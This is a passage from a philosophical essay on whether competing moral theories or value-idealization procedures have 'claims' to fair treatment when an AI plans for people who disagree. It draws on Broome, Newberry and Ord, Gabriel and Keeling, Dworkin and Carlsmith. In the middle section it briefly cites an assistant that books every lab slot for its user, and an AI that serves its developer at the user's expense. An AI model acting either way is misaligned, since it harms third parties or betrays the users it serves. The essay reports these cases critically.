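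This answers the charge of arbitrariness rather well, but it doesn't mean that theories have claims. A scientist who tests one hypothesis strictly and its rival leniently is biased, and we might say she is being unfair to the first. But the fault is in her reasoning, and it harms the people who rely on her results. Equal say is a rule against the same kind of bias.

Piller's fully informed expert has no uncertainty left, but would still hold a lottery between Ann and Bryant. By contrast, an expert who learned that total utilitarianism is false would stop giving it any weight in her decisions, and nobody would think she owed it another chance.

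### A parliament that deceives its members

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops Bostrom's parliamentary model and adds a voting method. In its example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one on which the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters but that of clams is negligible, 10% in one on which all animals matter, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. In an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates, each theory gets one delegate per percentage point of credence.

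If Kira followed her favorite theory, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine, which is acceptable on theories with a combined credence of 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

The delegates reach this compromise because of *proportional chances voting*. They negotiate, each casts one vote, and each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If 40 delegates insist on pork pie, it has a 40% chance of winning, a risk most of the others badly want to avoid. The 40 also have a reason to bargain, because they could easily lose. Under plurality voting, a bloc of 51 could ignore the other 49 every time.

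This sounds much like Broome. Larger groups get better odds and smaller ones still get some chance, just as weaker claims do in a weighted lottery. But in Newberry and Ord's final version the lottery never takes place, because they worry that it might select an option that almost everyone had shunned. Instead, the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, and then the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord themselves call this a deception, and point out that members of a real parliament would eventually see through it, whereas we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

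Suppose a mayor tried this on a hundred villagers who have to agree on where to dig a well. She tells them that each site's chance will match its share of the votes. Sixty vote for the north end, and the other 40 vote for sites elsewhere, believing they have a 40% chance between them. The mayor then announces that the north end has won because it got the most votes. The 40 can complain that she lied to them and, separately, that they had no chance, which on Broome's theory is the one thing a lottery could have given them. Kira's delegates can't make either complaint because they don't exist, and the theories they represent can't complain on their behalf.

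Newberry and Ord also count it as an advantage that the parliament works the same way whether 90 delegates represent one kind of utilitarianism or ten kinds that agree about dinner. This makes sense if the delegates are just a record of Kira's beliefs, but it would be strange if each theory were a separate claimant, since ten people with a claim to something usually have a greater claim together than one person has alone.

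The deception shows how Newberry and Ord regard theories, but it doesn't show that everyone must regard them that way. Someone who thought theories had claims could keep the lottery and accept the occasional bad result.

### Deals that nobody made

In a 2018 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky used a similar picture to plan how to divide grant money between what he called worldviews, which are sets of debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving. One worldview puts the long-term future first. Another focuses on people alive now or in the near future, and a third also gives substantial weight to animals.

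Karnofsky doubted that a single measure of good could settle the matter. The same uncertainty can favor opposite grants, depending on the unit of value. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. On average a chicken then counts for 0.5% of a human, so helping 300,000 chickens is worth as much as helping 1,500 people, which is better than a grant that helps 1,000 people. But if you measure value in chickens, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. The average is then astronomical, so the grant that helps people is better.

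One alternative is to put half of the money in a bucket for each view. Karnofsky suggested imagining the views as two agents with different goals who disagree about how to spend the money. An even split would be a first attempt at treating them fairly, although he called it "blunt and unprincipled". A better split would account for how plausible each worldview is and what deals the agents might make. For instance, they might agree that the long-term bucket gets extra money if the risk of civilization permanently collapsing within 100 years turns out to be above some level, and that the near-term buckets get extra if it is below another.

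Nobody made such a deal in advance, so Karnofsky proposed honoring the one the agents would have made when they knew less, which he called a "fairness agreement". If catastrophic risks now look worse than anyone would have guessed before studying them, the long-term bucket gets more, because the agents would have agreed to that.

Broome counts promises as a source of claims, but no one made this promise and no one received it. If Open Philanthropy had ignored it, the long-term worldview would not have been wronged. The people or animals that the money could have helped might have been worse off, but that would be true whether or not anyone had imagined a deal. Karnofsky also had ordinary reasons for spreading the money across several fields. Doing so lets an organization build expertise in case it changes its mind, and makes its advice useful to more donors.

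He also suggested that if two worldviews were equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of them, this might be a reason to give more to the other. That looks more like repaying a neglected party, but we can explain it too without supposing that the neglected worldview was wronged. The best opportunities are more likely to still be available where few people have been giving.

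### Does 40% confidence earn 40% of the money?

Jane wants to give away her fortune but can't decide between a moral theory on which she should pay for deworming pills for faraway children and one on which she should support local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think that if she has *x*% credence in a theory, she should spend *x*% of her resources as that theory recommends. They call this Proportionality.

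Proportionality is Broome's rule for sharing out a divisible good, with credences in place of the strengths of claims. If Jane has 60% credence in the theory that favors deworming and 40% in the theory that favors soup kitchens, deworming gets 60% of the money. This differs from maximizing expected value. Suppose that on each theory, a dollar does 5 units of good at the favored charity and 1 at the other. A dollar for deworming is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, and a dollar for soup kitchens 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. Jane would do the most good on average by giving everything to deworming. If she still ought to give 40% to soup kitchens, that raises the question of whether she somehow owes it to the other theory.

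Kaczmarek and colleagues encourage the thought by modeling each theory as an economic agent that starts with a "fair share of property rights" over Jane's resources and can trade with the others. Trade matters when a simple split would be wasteful. In another of their cases, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which she should pay for fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and she should pay for contraception. If she gave half the money to each, the donations would cancel out. But malaria nets do some good on both theories. If we score the canceled donations at 0 and giving everything to malaria nets at 3 on both theories, each agent gains 3 by agreeing to fund the nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a standard rule from bargaining theory, the Nash solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of gains. Funding only the nets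 gives a product of 3 × 3 = 9, and no other division of the money gives a larger one, so Jane should buy the nets.

It is hard to read credences as strengths of claims, because this bargaining ignores the overall size of each theory's stakes. If we multiplied every score on the anti-natalist theory by ten, so that everything mattered ten times as much, the deal would stay the same. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as a virtue, because it prevents a far-fetched theory with enormous stakes from determining the outcome. But claims are usually stronger when more is at stake. A person who will die without the medicine has a stronger claim to it than a person who will lose a finger. In Jane's case, a theory's share depends on a fact about Jane, which is how much she believes the theory.

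Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket when the options are indivisible. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man, George, in front of it. You have 10% credence in a theory on which you should push him and 90% in one on which you shouldn't. The lottery would give George a 10% chance of dying. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they also offer a version without a final draw. In that version, you choose the option that would have had the best chance of winning, which here means not pushing George.

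The version with the draw comes closest in this literature to a lottery that honors the claims of theories, and it is also where that idea looks worst. If you hold the draw and push George, he can object that you killed him because of a theory you thought was probably false. If you don't push him, the two strangers have at least lost something that mattered to them. It would be a mistake to say that the 10% theory, too, was entitled to its chance.

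In the working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd suggests that the claimants might be parts of a person. Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to having parts of yourself pull you in different directions. Perhaps one part is utilitarian and another is Kantian, and each should get its fair share. Lloyd offers this as a metaphor, and it is hard to turn it into anything more. For example, a woman who no longer feels drawn to her old religion may miss it, but she hasn't cheated the part of her that used to believe.

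Lloyd also quotes Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical". There is no obvious fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest assuming whatever gives sensible results overall. Lloyd disagrees and thinks each theory's agent should fall back on its fair share, but even he gets that share from an analogy with free markets. When real people bargain, what they can fall back on depends on what they own and what others owe them, and nobody may adjust it to make a model work better.

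None of this refutes Proportionality. Splitting the money may be a reasonable compromise for someone who can't make up her mind, and Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that their approach has other attractions, such as not requiring her to compare scores across theories. But if Jane gives everything to deworming, the soup kitchen's customers are the ones who go without soup. Whether they have a claim depends on what she owes them, which her confidence in a theory doesn't settle.

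### Conceptions of the good and the people who hold them

In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), the political philosopher John Rawls discusses how fairness bears on conceptions of the good, which are people's views about what is worth pursuing in life. Examples include a religious vocation and a life devoted to art or to making money. Like procedures, these conceptions conflict, and a society can't suit all of them equally.

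In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls treated persons, not conceptions of the good, as the parties to a fair agreement. He asked which principles people would agree on in an "original position", where nobody knows her own talents, social position or conception of the good. Because nobody there can design principles to suit herself, he thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair. He described this starting point as "fair between individuals as moral persons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* likewise describes the parties as free and equal persons.

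Hiding these conceptions from everyone may also be fair to the conceptions themselves, since none gets an advantage, but treating conceptions equally is not the same as treating people equally. For example, a free society might suit people who like to travel and try new things, while a strict religious community slowly loses its young members. The religion has then done worse than the taste for travel. If this is unfair, it is unfair to the remaining believers, who might complain that the law makes their way of life needlessly difficult. Once a view has no believers, no one is left to make that complaint. An AI that ignored the ancient Greek ideal of glorious death in battle would not be unfair to anyone alive who doesn't share it.

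In his later work, Rawls still connected moral views with the people who hold them. In *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical*, he wrote about conceptions of the good that members of democratic societies affirm, and about religious and philosophical doctrines likely to last and gain adherents. Saying that a state should be fair to Catholicism means nearly the same as saying that it should be fair to Catholics.

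Procedures A, B and C are harder to replace in this way, because they may have no adherents. The 60 people whom procedure A favors don't have to believe in it or even have heard of it. Some might think, on reflection, that B was the better method, although A would give them their cities. Their connection to A is that they would like its result.

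## Do the people a procedure favors have a claim to it?

The 60 people whom procedure A favors are more promising claimants than A itself. An AI's builders can owe things to people, and these people would get cities they would want on reflection. But liking a result doesn't give anyone a claim to it, just as needing an onion doesn't give Piller a claim to his neighbor's. The 60 would have a claim to A only if it brought them a good that someone owes them.

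### Choosing principles for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues against aiming to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. He thinks any current theory is very unlikely to capture the whole truth, since each of the main Western candidates either has implications that seem clearly wrong or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the truth couldn't expect to convince everyone else with evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building that theory into a powerful AI anyway would impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination.

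He adds that the parliamentary model doesn't solve this problem. Kira's imaginary delegates may help her decide what to eat, but if she used them to choose dinner for a whole city, she would still have to justify the menu to people who don't share her credences. Procedures A, B and C face the same difficulty. Even if A did lead everyone toward the moral truth, the 40 people who lost out might have no way of knowing that, and they would think the cities reflected someone else's opinion.

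Gabriel therefore asks how free and equal people who disagree could fairly choose principles for AI. They can keep their beliefs and accept the same principle for different reasons. One approach is to look for principles that people around the world already share, such as human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Another is to ask what people would choose behind the "veil of ignorance" in Rawls's original position. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safety, and might insist that AI benefit the worst off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* notes, as an advantage of choosing principles this way, that the public can assess a principle more easily than a huge dataset of individual choices. Gabriel also considers combining people's views with something like a voting rule. But people's preferences are often inconsistent, and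 economists have proved that every such rule breaks some modest-looking requirement.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current methods: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution. They conclude that none of these gives an AI's answer enough justification or political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree about a moral question.

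Gabriel argues against dominating people, which supports the idea that people are the claimants. But his argument protects all hundred people equally. The 30 who would want farms can object if someone imposes cities on them, just as the 60 can object to farms. So each person has a claim to a fair choice, but we need a further argument to show that anyone has a claim to the result she would like.

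### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) come closer to Broome's language in *A Matter of Principle?*, whose subtitle describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They criticize the popular goals of making AI follow human intentions and of making it helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither goal gives an AI enough guidance when it deals with several parties who want different things, and that neither addresses the need to justify the AI's actions to the people they affect, who have different beliefs about value. They think an AI should instead follow principles that come out of a fair process.

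Gabriel and Keeling's chapter in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) names four parties to alignment: the AI, its user, its developer and society. Suppose a scientist's AI assistant books every free slot in a shared laboratory for her. It has served her well but left her colleagues with nowhere to work. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", so the colleagues' interests count as well as the user's. Developers have interests too, but they also have power over everyone else. Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) highlights a kind of misalignment that Gabriel and Keeling identified, in which an AI advances its developer's interests at the user's expense.

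People's claims on an assistant depend on their relationship to it. On Gabriel and Keeling's account, an assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits her when she asks it to and in the way she expects. People who don't use the assistant can expect it to take their interests into account. Everyone it affects can ask for a justification that doesn't depend on their sharing the developer's view of the good life.

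Value-idealization procedures fit this account awkwardly because they are meant to benefit people who haven't asked, sometimes in ways those people wouldn't expect. It is also unclear whether predicting that someone would agree counts as justifying anything to her. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between reasoning alone and arguing with the people affected, who can answer back. An AI that correctly predicted that the 30 would accept the cities after ten years of reflection would still have reasoned alone, because it would not have talked to them.

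For Gabriel and Keeling, fairness is mainly a matter of process and justification, whereas for Broome it consists in satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract published by the AIH Lab in Hong Kong, combines the two accounts. It starts from Gabriel's view that alignment depends on a fair way of choosing principles, and proposes Broome's rule of proportion for treating people fairly when they disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. It also applies the rule to the decisions that AI systems then make, which would therefore have to include some randomness.

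The abstract doesn't name the speaker, who was probably Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. AIH Lab's *The Philosophy of AI* (2025), a workshop announcement about Gabriel's work, lists her among the participants, although another AIH Lab page for the same date has a different list without her. The stronger evidence is her very similar argument in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (Vredenburgh, 2025), which uses Broome's theory to criticize decision thresholds. If a bank lends only to people with credit scores of 700 or more, someone with 701 gets the whole loan and someone with 699 gets nothing, although their claims are almost equal. Vredenburgh argues that thresholds are sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer, especially where the criteria are arbitrary and highly standardized.

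The talk gives a related reason to take Broome seriously in the case of AI. Many organizations may use the same algorithm and share the same data. If one bank turns you down for a silly reason, you can try another, but that won't help if every bank uses the same system. A single AI that planned a whole territory would be the extreme case, since nobody there would have an alternative.

### What would anyone receive?

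With loans, the good is easy to identify. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) likewise proposes random methods that take account of people's claims to scarce things such as jobs, welfare benefits and life-saving medicines. These goods are easy to identify too, since Ann gets a job if she wins the lottery for it.

If the AI follows A, the 60 get homes in a city and the goods that come with them, such as a nearby hospital or the company of many strangers. A is only the means of providing these goods. If B had also recommended cities, the 60 would have had no reason to care which procedure the AI followed. Any claim they have to A must therefore come from a claim to something that A's result would bring them.

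The good also differs from a kidney in that all 60 can have it at once. They can all live in the cities, so they compete with the people who would do better on farms or with the land left wild, not with each other. This makes the choice more like choosing a railway's route than choosing a patient for a transplant.

Up to now, a procedure has favored a person when its result gives effect to her values. That is too loose for deciding who has a claim, because someone who thinks of A as "her" procedure could mean any of these things:

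- She endorses the method. She thinks that giving each person one vote is the right way to combine people's values, whatever comes of it.
- The result matches her present values. She wants cities now, as she is.
- The result serves her interests. Her life would go better in the cities, whether or not she knows it.

One person can favor different procedures depending on whether we consider the method he endorses, the result he wants now, or the result that serves his interests. Oskar, one of the hundred, belongs to a small religious community and thinks each moral tradition should get one vote, so he endorses B's method. He loves forests and currently wants the land left wild, which is C's result. He also has kidney disease and needs dialysis three times a week. He could get it under any of the plans, but only the cities would have a clinic within an hour of his home. A's result, the cities,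 therefore serves his interests best, and he would want it too if he thought hard about his illness.

The totals can differ in the same way. Suppose the hundred people divide as follows.

| What we count | A (cities) | B (farms) | C (wild land) | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who endorse the method | 20 | 45 | 15 | 20 |
| People whose present values match the result | 35 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
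| People whose interests the result serves best | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

B has the most supporters as a method, while C's result is the most popular now. The bottom row repeats the original figures for A, B and C, which counted idealized values. Idealized values and interests can differ. Gabriel points out that many philosophers think a fully informed and logical person could still want something that harms her. For these hundred people, though, we can suppose that each of them would, on reflection, want what is best for her.

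### A monument and a meal

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) asked how we should compare what different people stand to gain or lose. In one example, a man would willingly go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thinks the man's claim to our help with the monument is still weaker than a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

A subjective standard, in Scanlon's terms, measures claims only by the preferences of the people affected. It would rank the monument above the meal, which most of us find very hard to accept. We seem to use an objective standard instead, on which hunger is urgent however the hungry person feels about it. Scanlon was not sure we can justify this, and he found the reasons for objective standards inconclusive and possibly circular. A circle might arise if food is more urgent than a monument only because most people care more about food,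 since we would then still be relying on preferences, in this case the majority's.

Even so, the example counts against the view that endorsing a method gives people a claim to it. Suppose the 45 who endorse B feel so strongly that each would give up a tenth of her income to have the AI follow it. That would show how much they want B, but not why anyone owes it to them. They might say that B should win because it is the right method. If they are right, everyone has a reason to use B, including people who have never heard of it. But like the officer's reason to send the talented soldier, this would be a good reason that doesn't depend on anyone being owed anything.

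Present values do a little better, since they at least concern how people want to live, but they are a poor measure of what people can claim. Someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want very little, as Gabriel notes, citing the economist Amartya Sen. For example, a woman who grew up far from any school might not mention schools when the AI's builders ask what she wants. If they measured her claims by her wishes, she would get less from the AI because she had been given less before.

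Defenders of present values have a good reply. The man with the monument is asking for other people's help, whereas the AI is going to reshape the hundred people's surroundings whatever they do. If he had already built his monument and C's plan required the AI to demolish it, his objection would seem much stronger than his request for money did. We don't have to share his religion to see that he loses something important if he can no longer practice it.

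This reply works, but it turns his values into an interest. He can claim the chance to live by his beliefs, and other people have an equally strong claim to live by theirs. He can't claim that the whole territory should reflect his religion. If the planners can route a road around the monument, they can meet his claim without following a different procedure.

### Wanting other people to live differently

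Some preferences concern only other people. Gabriel cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for the worry that if we automatically count preferences about other people's conduct, we may restrict those people's freedom or happiness. Gabriel's example is beliefs about other people's sexuality and private lives.

Dworkin had earlier distinguished *personal* preferences, which are about what you get, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a town deciding between a swimming pool and a theater. Some residents never swim but want the pool because they admire athletes or think the theater is immoral. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from theirs as well as her own. Dworkin called this a form of double counting and thought it failed to treat the theatergoers as equals.

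Leaving out external preferences can change who wins. Suppose only 15 of the 35 people whose present values match the cities want to live in one. The other 20 would stay in the countryside but think that city life would make their neighbors more broad-minded. Suppose also that 12 of the 40 people whose present values match the wild land want to walk or camp there, while the other 28 never would but disapprove of people who build on forests. All 25 who want farms want to farm themselves. If we count all these preferences, C leads with 40 against 35 and 25. If we count only personal preferences, B leads with 25 against 15 and 12.

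The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that no preference here is counted twice. The resident who admires athletes has one preference, and the town counts it once, just as it counts the swimmer's once. If the town ignored his preference, it would be counting the swimmer's but not his.

Hart seems right about the arithmetic, at least if we are holding a vote. But if we are looking for claims, we can exclude most external preferences without Dworkin's argument. A claim in Broome's sense is a claim to a good that the claimant would receive, and the man who never swims doesn't receive a pool. Derek Parfit's example supports the same point. You meet a stranger on a train who has a disease that doctors think is fatal, and you strongly hope he recovers. He recovers years later, when you have forgotten him. You got what you wanted, but it is hard to believe that his recovery made your life go better.

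Endorsing a method is nearly always an external preference, because it is a view about how everyone's values should count. One of the 45 who endorse B might have no stake in the territory. Endorsement is the weakest of the three grounds for a claim because it fails both Scanlon's test and Dworkin's.

The distinction between personal and external preferences is harder to draw when people have to live together. A farmer may want her neighbors to farm because they share an irrigation channel and she can't maintain it alone. Her wish is about other people, but she has a personal reason for it. We can sort such cases by asking whether the person's own life would go worse if the wish went unfulfilled. The farmer's life would go worse, while the lives of the 28 who disapprove of building on forests would not, or only slightly.

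Some of the 28 might answer that they don't care how other people behave and want the forest to survive for its own sake. They could be right that it should. Gabriel gives the environment's intrinsic value as an example of what an AI concerned only with human interests would miss. But even if there is a reason to protect the forest, that protection isn't owed to the people who recognize the reason, just as the duty to look after the Taj Mahal isn't owed to its admirers.

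### When does an interest become a claim?

Interests pass these tests more easily. Oskar needs dialysis, so his interest in living near a clinic doesn't depend on how strongly he wants to live there, and he is the one who benefits from the treatment.

They don't pass perfectly. An old man in a strict religious community may be lonely and miserable if the young people leave for the cities. That is a real loss to him, not just an opinion about how they should live. But the only way to spare him would be to keep the young people where they are, and they don't owe him that.

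Gabriel objects more generally that having an interest in something doesn't entitle you to it. Stealing might be in your interest, but you usually have no right to steal. So we still need to explain why the builders would owe Oskar or anyone else a life in the cities.

One possible explanation is the AI's power over people's lives. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) draws on Rawls's view that principles of justice apply to institutions with a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances. It argues that some AI systems already have this impact, because they help decide who gets bail, welfare, public housing or a loan. They can also change the people they assess. A borrower whom a credit-scoring system labels risky has to pay more, which makes her more likely to default.

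An AI that decided whether a whole territory should have cities, farms or forests would affect people's lives far more deeply than a debating society's vote on the good life. It would determine what their homes are like, which jobs exist and how far they live from a doctor. This is the best reply to someone who thinks the hundred people are only having a disagreement about values.

But Gabriel's argument doesn't establish that anyone has a claim to a particular procedure. In the territory, it would require the AI to respect basic liberties, give people fair opportunities, and operate on grounds that people could accept despite their disagreements. A, B and C might all meet those requirements, and the 60 and the 30 could each still ask why the AI should do better by them than justice demands.

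Another explanation is that the builders have taken on a responsibility to these people. Lange argues that AI developers can have fiduciary duties to their users, like a trustee's duties to the people whose money she manages. On his account, the developer must have control over the user's interests and must have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in them, and the user must reasonably rely on this. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have it over their workers without owing them such duties. A company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned has undertaken to act in the user's interest, even if it denies this in its terms of service. Lange stresses that the developer owes these duties to the user herself.

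Lange is writing about the assistants that companies sell today, and he leaves conflicts between users for later work. But his idea extends naturally to the territory. Suppose the builders announce that their AI will plan the land on behalf of all hundred people, and the hundred give up their own plans because of this. The builders would then owe each of them some care for her interests, the 30 and the 10 as much as the 60. Since they can't build cities, farms and a wilderness on the same land, they would face competing claims, which is the kind of situation Broome's theory is about.

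If the builders had made no announcement and nobody had relied on them, the case for claims would be weaker, because it would rest on people's needs, and only some needs give rise to claims. Oskar's need for nearby dialysis probably would, but a healthy person's need for good restaurants probably wouldn't, even if she would be happier in the cities.

### How strong would the claim be?

If the claim rests on interests, its strength should depend on how much a person would lose if the AI followed another procedure, and on how urgent that loss is. The original example assumed equal stakes, so each of the 60 claims to A is as strong as each of the 30 claims to B and the 10 to C. In a real population, the stakes would vary a great deal.

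Petra, who is healthy and likes growing vegetables, would do best on a farm. Suppose we score each person's life from 0 to 10.

| | A (cities) | B (farms) | C (wild land) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskar | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Petra | 7 | 8 | 7 |

A favors Oskar and B favors Petra, so by a simple count each procedure has one supporter. But Petra loses only 1 point if B isn't chosen, while Oskar loses 4 points under B and 6 under C. If the strength of a claim were proportional to the loss, his claim to A would be four to six times as strong as hers to B. On Scanlon's view the difference might be larger still, because being close to medical care is more urgent than having a vegetable garden.

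Oskar's claim probably isn't very strong, though. A, B and C are on the list only because a sensible judge would not veto any of their plans. If B's plan would leave Oskar to die, the builders should reject it or add a clinic to it without waiting for a lottery. Anyone with a very strong claim against B has an argument for removing B from the list. The stricter the tests for the list, the less anyone can lose by the choice between the procedures that pass.

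That leaves most people with modest claims, such as a claim to a shorter commute or a job that suits them. Some claims would be stronger, because an AI's plan for a territory could last a lifetime and there would be no second AI to turn to, but few would resemble Ann's claim to a kidney. Modest claims could still set the odds of a lottery, since the odds depend only on the ratio between claims, but other considerations can outweigh them more easily. Ann's and Bryant's claims are strong enough that a hospital needs a very good reason to skip the coin toss. If most people stand to lose only a pleasant garden or a shorter commute, the builders might need little reason to skip the lottery.

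## Is the conflict between people or within each person?

Oskar and Petra need different things from the territory, and the AI can't give both of them the life that suits them best. In Mara's case, the conflict is between three plans for the same person, because procedures A, B and C would each lead her to want a different one.

Broome's fairness requirement compares different people, such as Ann and Bryant. If the AI builds cities, it isn't obvious that the Mara who would have wanted farms is someone the AI could have treated unfairly.

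### One child's gamble and two children's

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, imagine a ten-year-old, Albert, with a considerable visual impairment. A stranger can either intervene to keep his sight as it is or do nothing, which gives it a 50% chance of becoming perfect and a 50% chance of getting somewhat worse. They score his life at 0.8 with his present sight and 1 with perfect sight. Suppose worse sight would lower the score to 0.7. Doing nothing then gives him an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, compared with 0.8 if she intervenes. Even if his sight gets worse, the stranger can tell him that she did the best she could for him with the information she had.

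Another case adds Bob, who has the same impairment. Bob has the chance of perfect sight and Albert has the risk of worse sight. If the stranger does nothing, Bob can expect 0.9 and Albert 0.75. The total is 1.65, the same as if Albert had both the chance and the risk while Bob stayed at 0.8. But now she can tell Albert only that she exposed him to a risk for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that some gambles we can justify within one life are unjustifiable when one person bears the risk and another gets the benefit.

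Mara's three plans look more like Albert's two possible futures than like Albert and Bob. If the AI builds cities, the Mara who would have wanted farms doesn't lose out for somebody else's sake.

This affects whether a draw is worth holding. Suppose that only Mara's life is at stake and that each idealized Mara scores the plans on the same scale.

| | Cities | Farms | Wild land |
|---|---|---|---|
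| Mara with more facts (A) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Mara after reflecting alone (B) | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Mara after reflecting with others (C) | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

If we trust the three versions equally, the farms are the best compromise for Mara. A draw with equal odds would give her 5.8 on average, 0.9 less than the farms would. Tossing a coin for the kidney makes the hospital's choice fairer without reducing Ann and Bryant's combined expected benefit. Drawing lots for Mara makes her worse off on average, and the example includes nobody else who could be treated more fairly as a result.

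Mara's case is harder than Albert's in one respect, because everyone knows that good eyesight is better for Albert. In a footnote, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey suggest that we could measure a person's good by what an "ideally rational version" of that person would prefer. Their argument doesn't depend on this measure, which assumes that each person has one such version. Mara has three. If dust from the farms would give her asthma, that counts against the farms whichever version we consult. But whether she would be happier among strangers or among orchards may depend on which version we trust. She would then have only one claim, and it would be unclear what she has a claim to.

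### Which Mara should the AI listen to?

Choosing a version would be easier if we could improve Mara's knowledge while holding her values fixed. As Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values*, we could do this for a machine whose goal is written down in one place. Human values are a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, so a procedure has to settle conflicts that the person hasn't settled, and different procedures can settle them differently.

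One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists who are glad they changed. We can't tell from a reader's approval whether the novel brainwashed her or showed her something, because successful brainwashing would also leave her approving. For the same reason, the builders can't settle the matter by asking the three idealized Maras, since A's and B's Maras would probably each endorse the procedure that produced them.

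People can have conflicting desires before anyone idealizes their values. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want this. Most procedures would remove the first desire, but Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should automatically take priority. Arbital describes a man who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The article suggests offering him all three at once, working out which he would enjoy most, or letting him choose his own toppings. None of these ways of helping him involves being fair to his preference for onions.

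Idealization might change Mara so much that her versions would amount to different people. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that present-day Joe can't understand and whom Joe might reasonably regard as an alien. If B's Mara is that remote from the real one, the builders have less reason to do what she wants, and they don't owe her anything as a new person. The line between Mara and Petra could still matter. Steuwer, in *One by one*, argues that the separateness of persons matters even if it is unimportant whether anyone remains the same person over time.

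Carlsmith considers picking randomly among idealized selves, averaging their values, or having them vote. He notes that choosing among these methods raises the original problem again, although some choices are safe, such as not spending his life eating bricks, which hardly any plausible version of him would want to do. He concludes that "your counterfactual self does not bind you". He treats idealized selves as advisors and thinks it is up to him which of them to trust. If that is right, the three Maras are like three consultants who disagree. Ignoring a consultant may be a mistake, but it doesn't deprive her of anything she was owed. Only the real Mara has a plausible grievance, if nobody asked her which advice she wanted to take.

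### When one person's values decide for everyone

Mara shares the territory with other people, so the way a procedure idealizes her can also affect them. The other two of the three choices inside a procedure create direct conflicts between people. If the builders leave out the children's values, the adults gain influence that the children lose. If the builders give one vote to each tradition instead of one to each person, members of large traditions lose influence to members of small ones.

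The choice of how to idealize people affects them less directly. Suppose nine villagers will decide by majority between cities and farms. Four would want cities however the AI idealized them, and four would want farms. The ninth, Mara, could go either way. If the AI gives everyone more facts, she chooses cities, which win by five to four. If it has everyone reflect alone, she chooses farms, which win by five to four. The choice of method doesn't change what the other eight want, but it determines whether they get it, because it changes Mara's vote.

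A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argued that early steps of idealization can change the balance of power within a group and between one person's conflicting desires. On Broome's theory, only the effect on the group could call for a lottery. If the eight have claims to the lives that would suit them, a draw between the two methods gives each a chance. Mara has one claim, like everyone else, however many versions of her the procedures can produce.

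The builders might not need to draw lots over how to idealize people. The AI has to choose a single plan for the land, but it could let each person choose her own method of idealization. Mara might ask for more facts, while Petra might ask for ten years of reflection. The only remaining questions would be whose values to include and how to combine them.

Carlsmith gives two reasons to be cautious about relying on people's present views in this way. Mara may be as torn about the methods as she is about cities and farms. Someone else may pick a method that locks in his current opinions before he learns anything, and if his choice is final, nobody can correct the mistake. In the village, his eight neighbors might have to live with it too. Still, letting people choose seems better than drawing lots for them, at least when they have a view about the methods, because it gives them a say in how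 the AI interprets them.

### Can people who don't exist have a claim?

None of the idealized Maras will exist, including the one described by the procedure the draw selects. Procedure A predicts what Mara would want if she had more facts, but it doesn't give her those facts, so the woman who moves to the city will be Mara as she is now.

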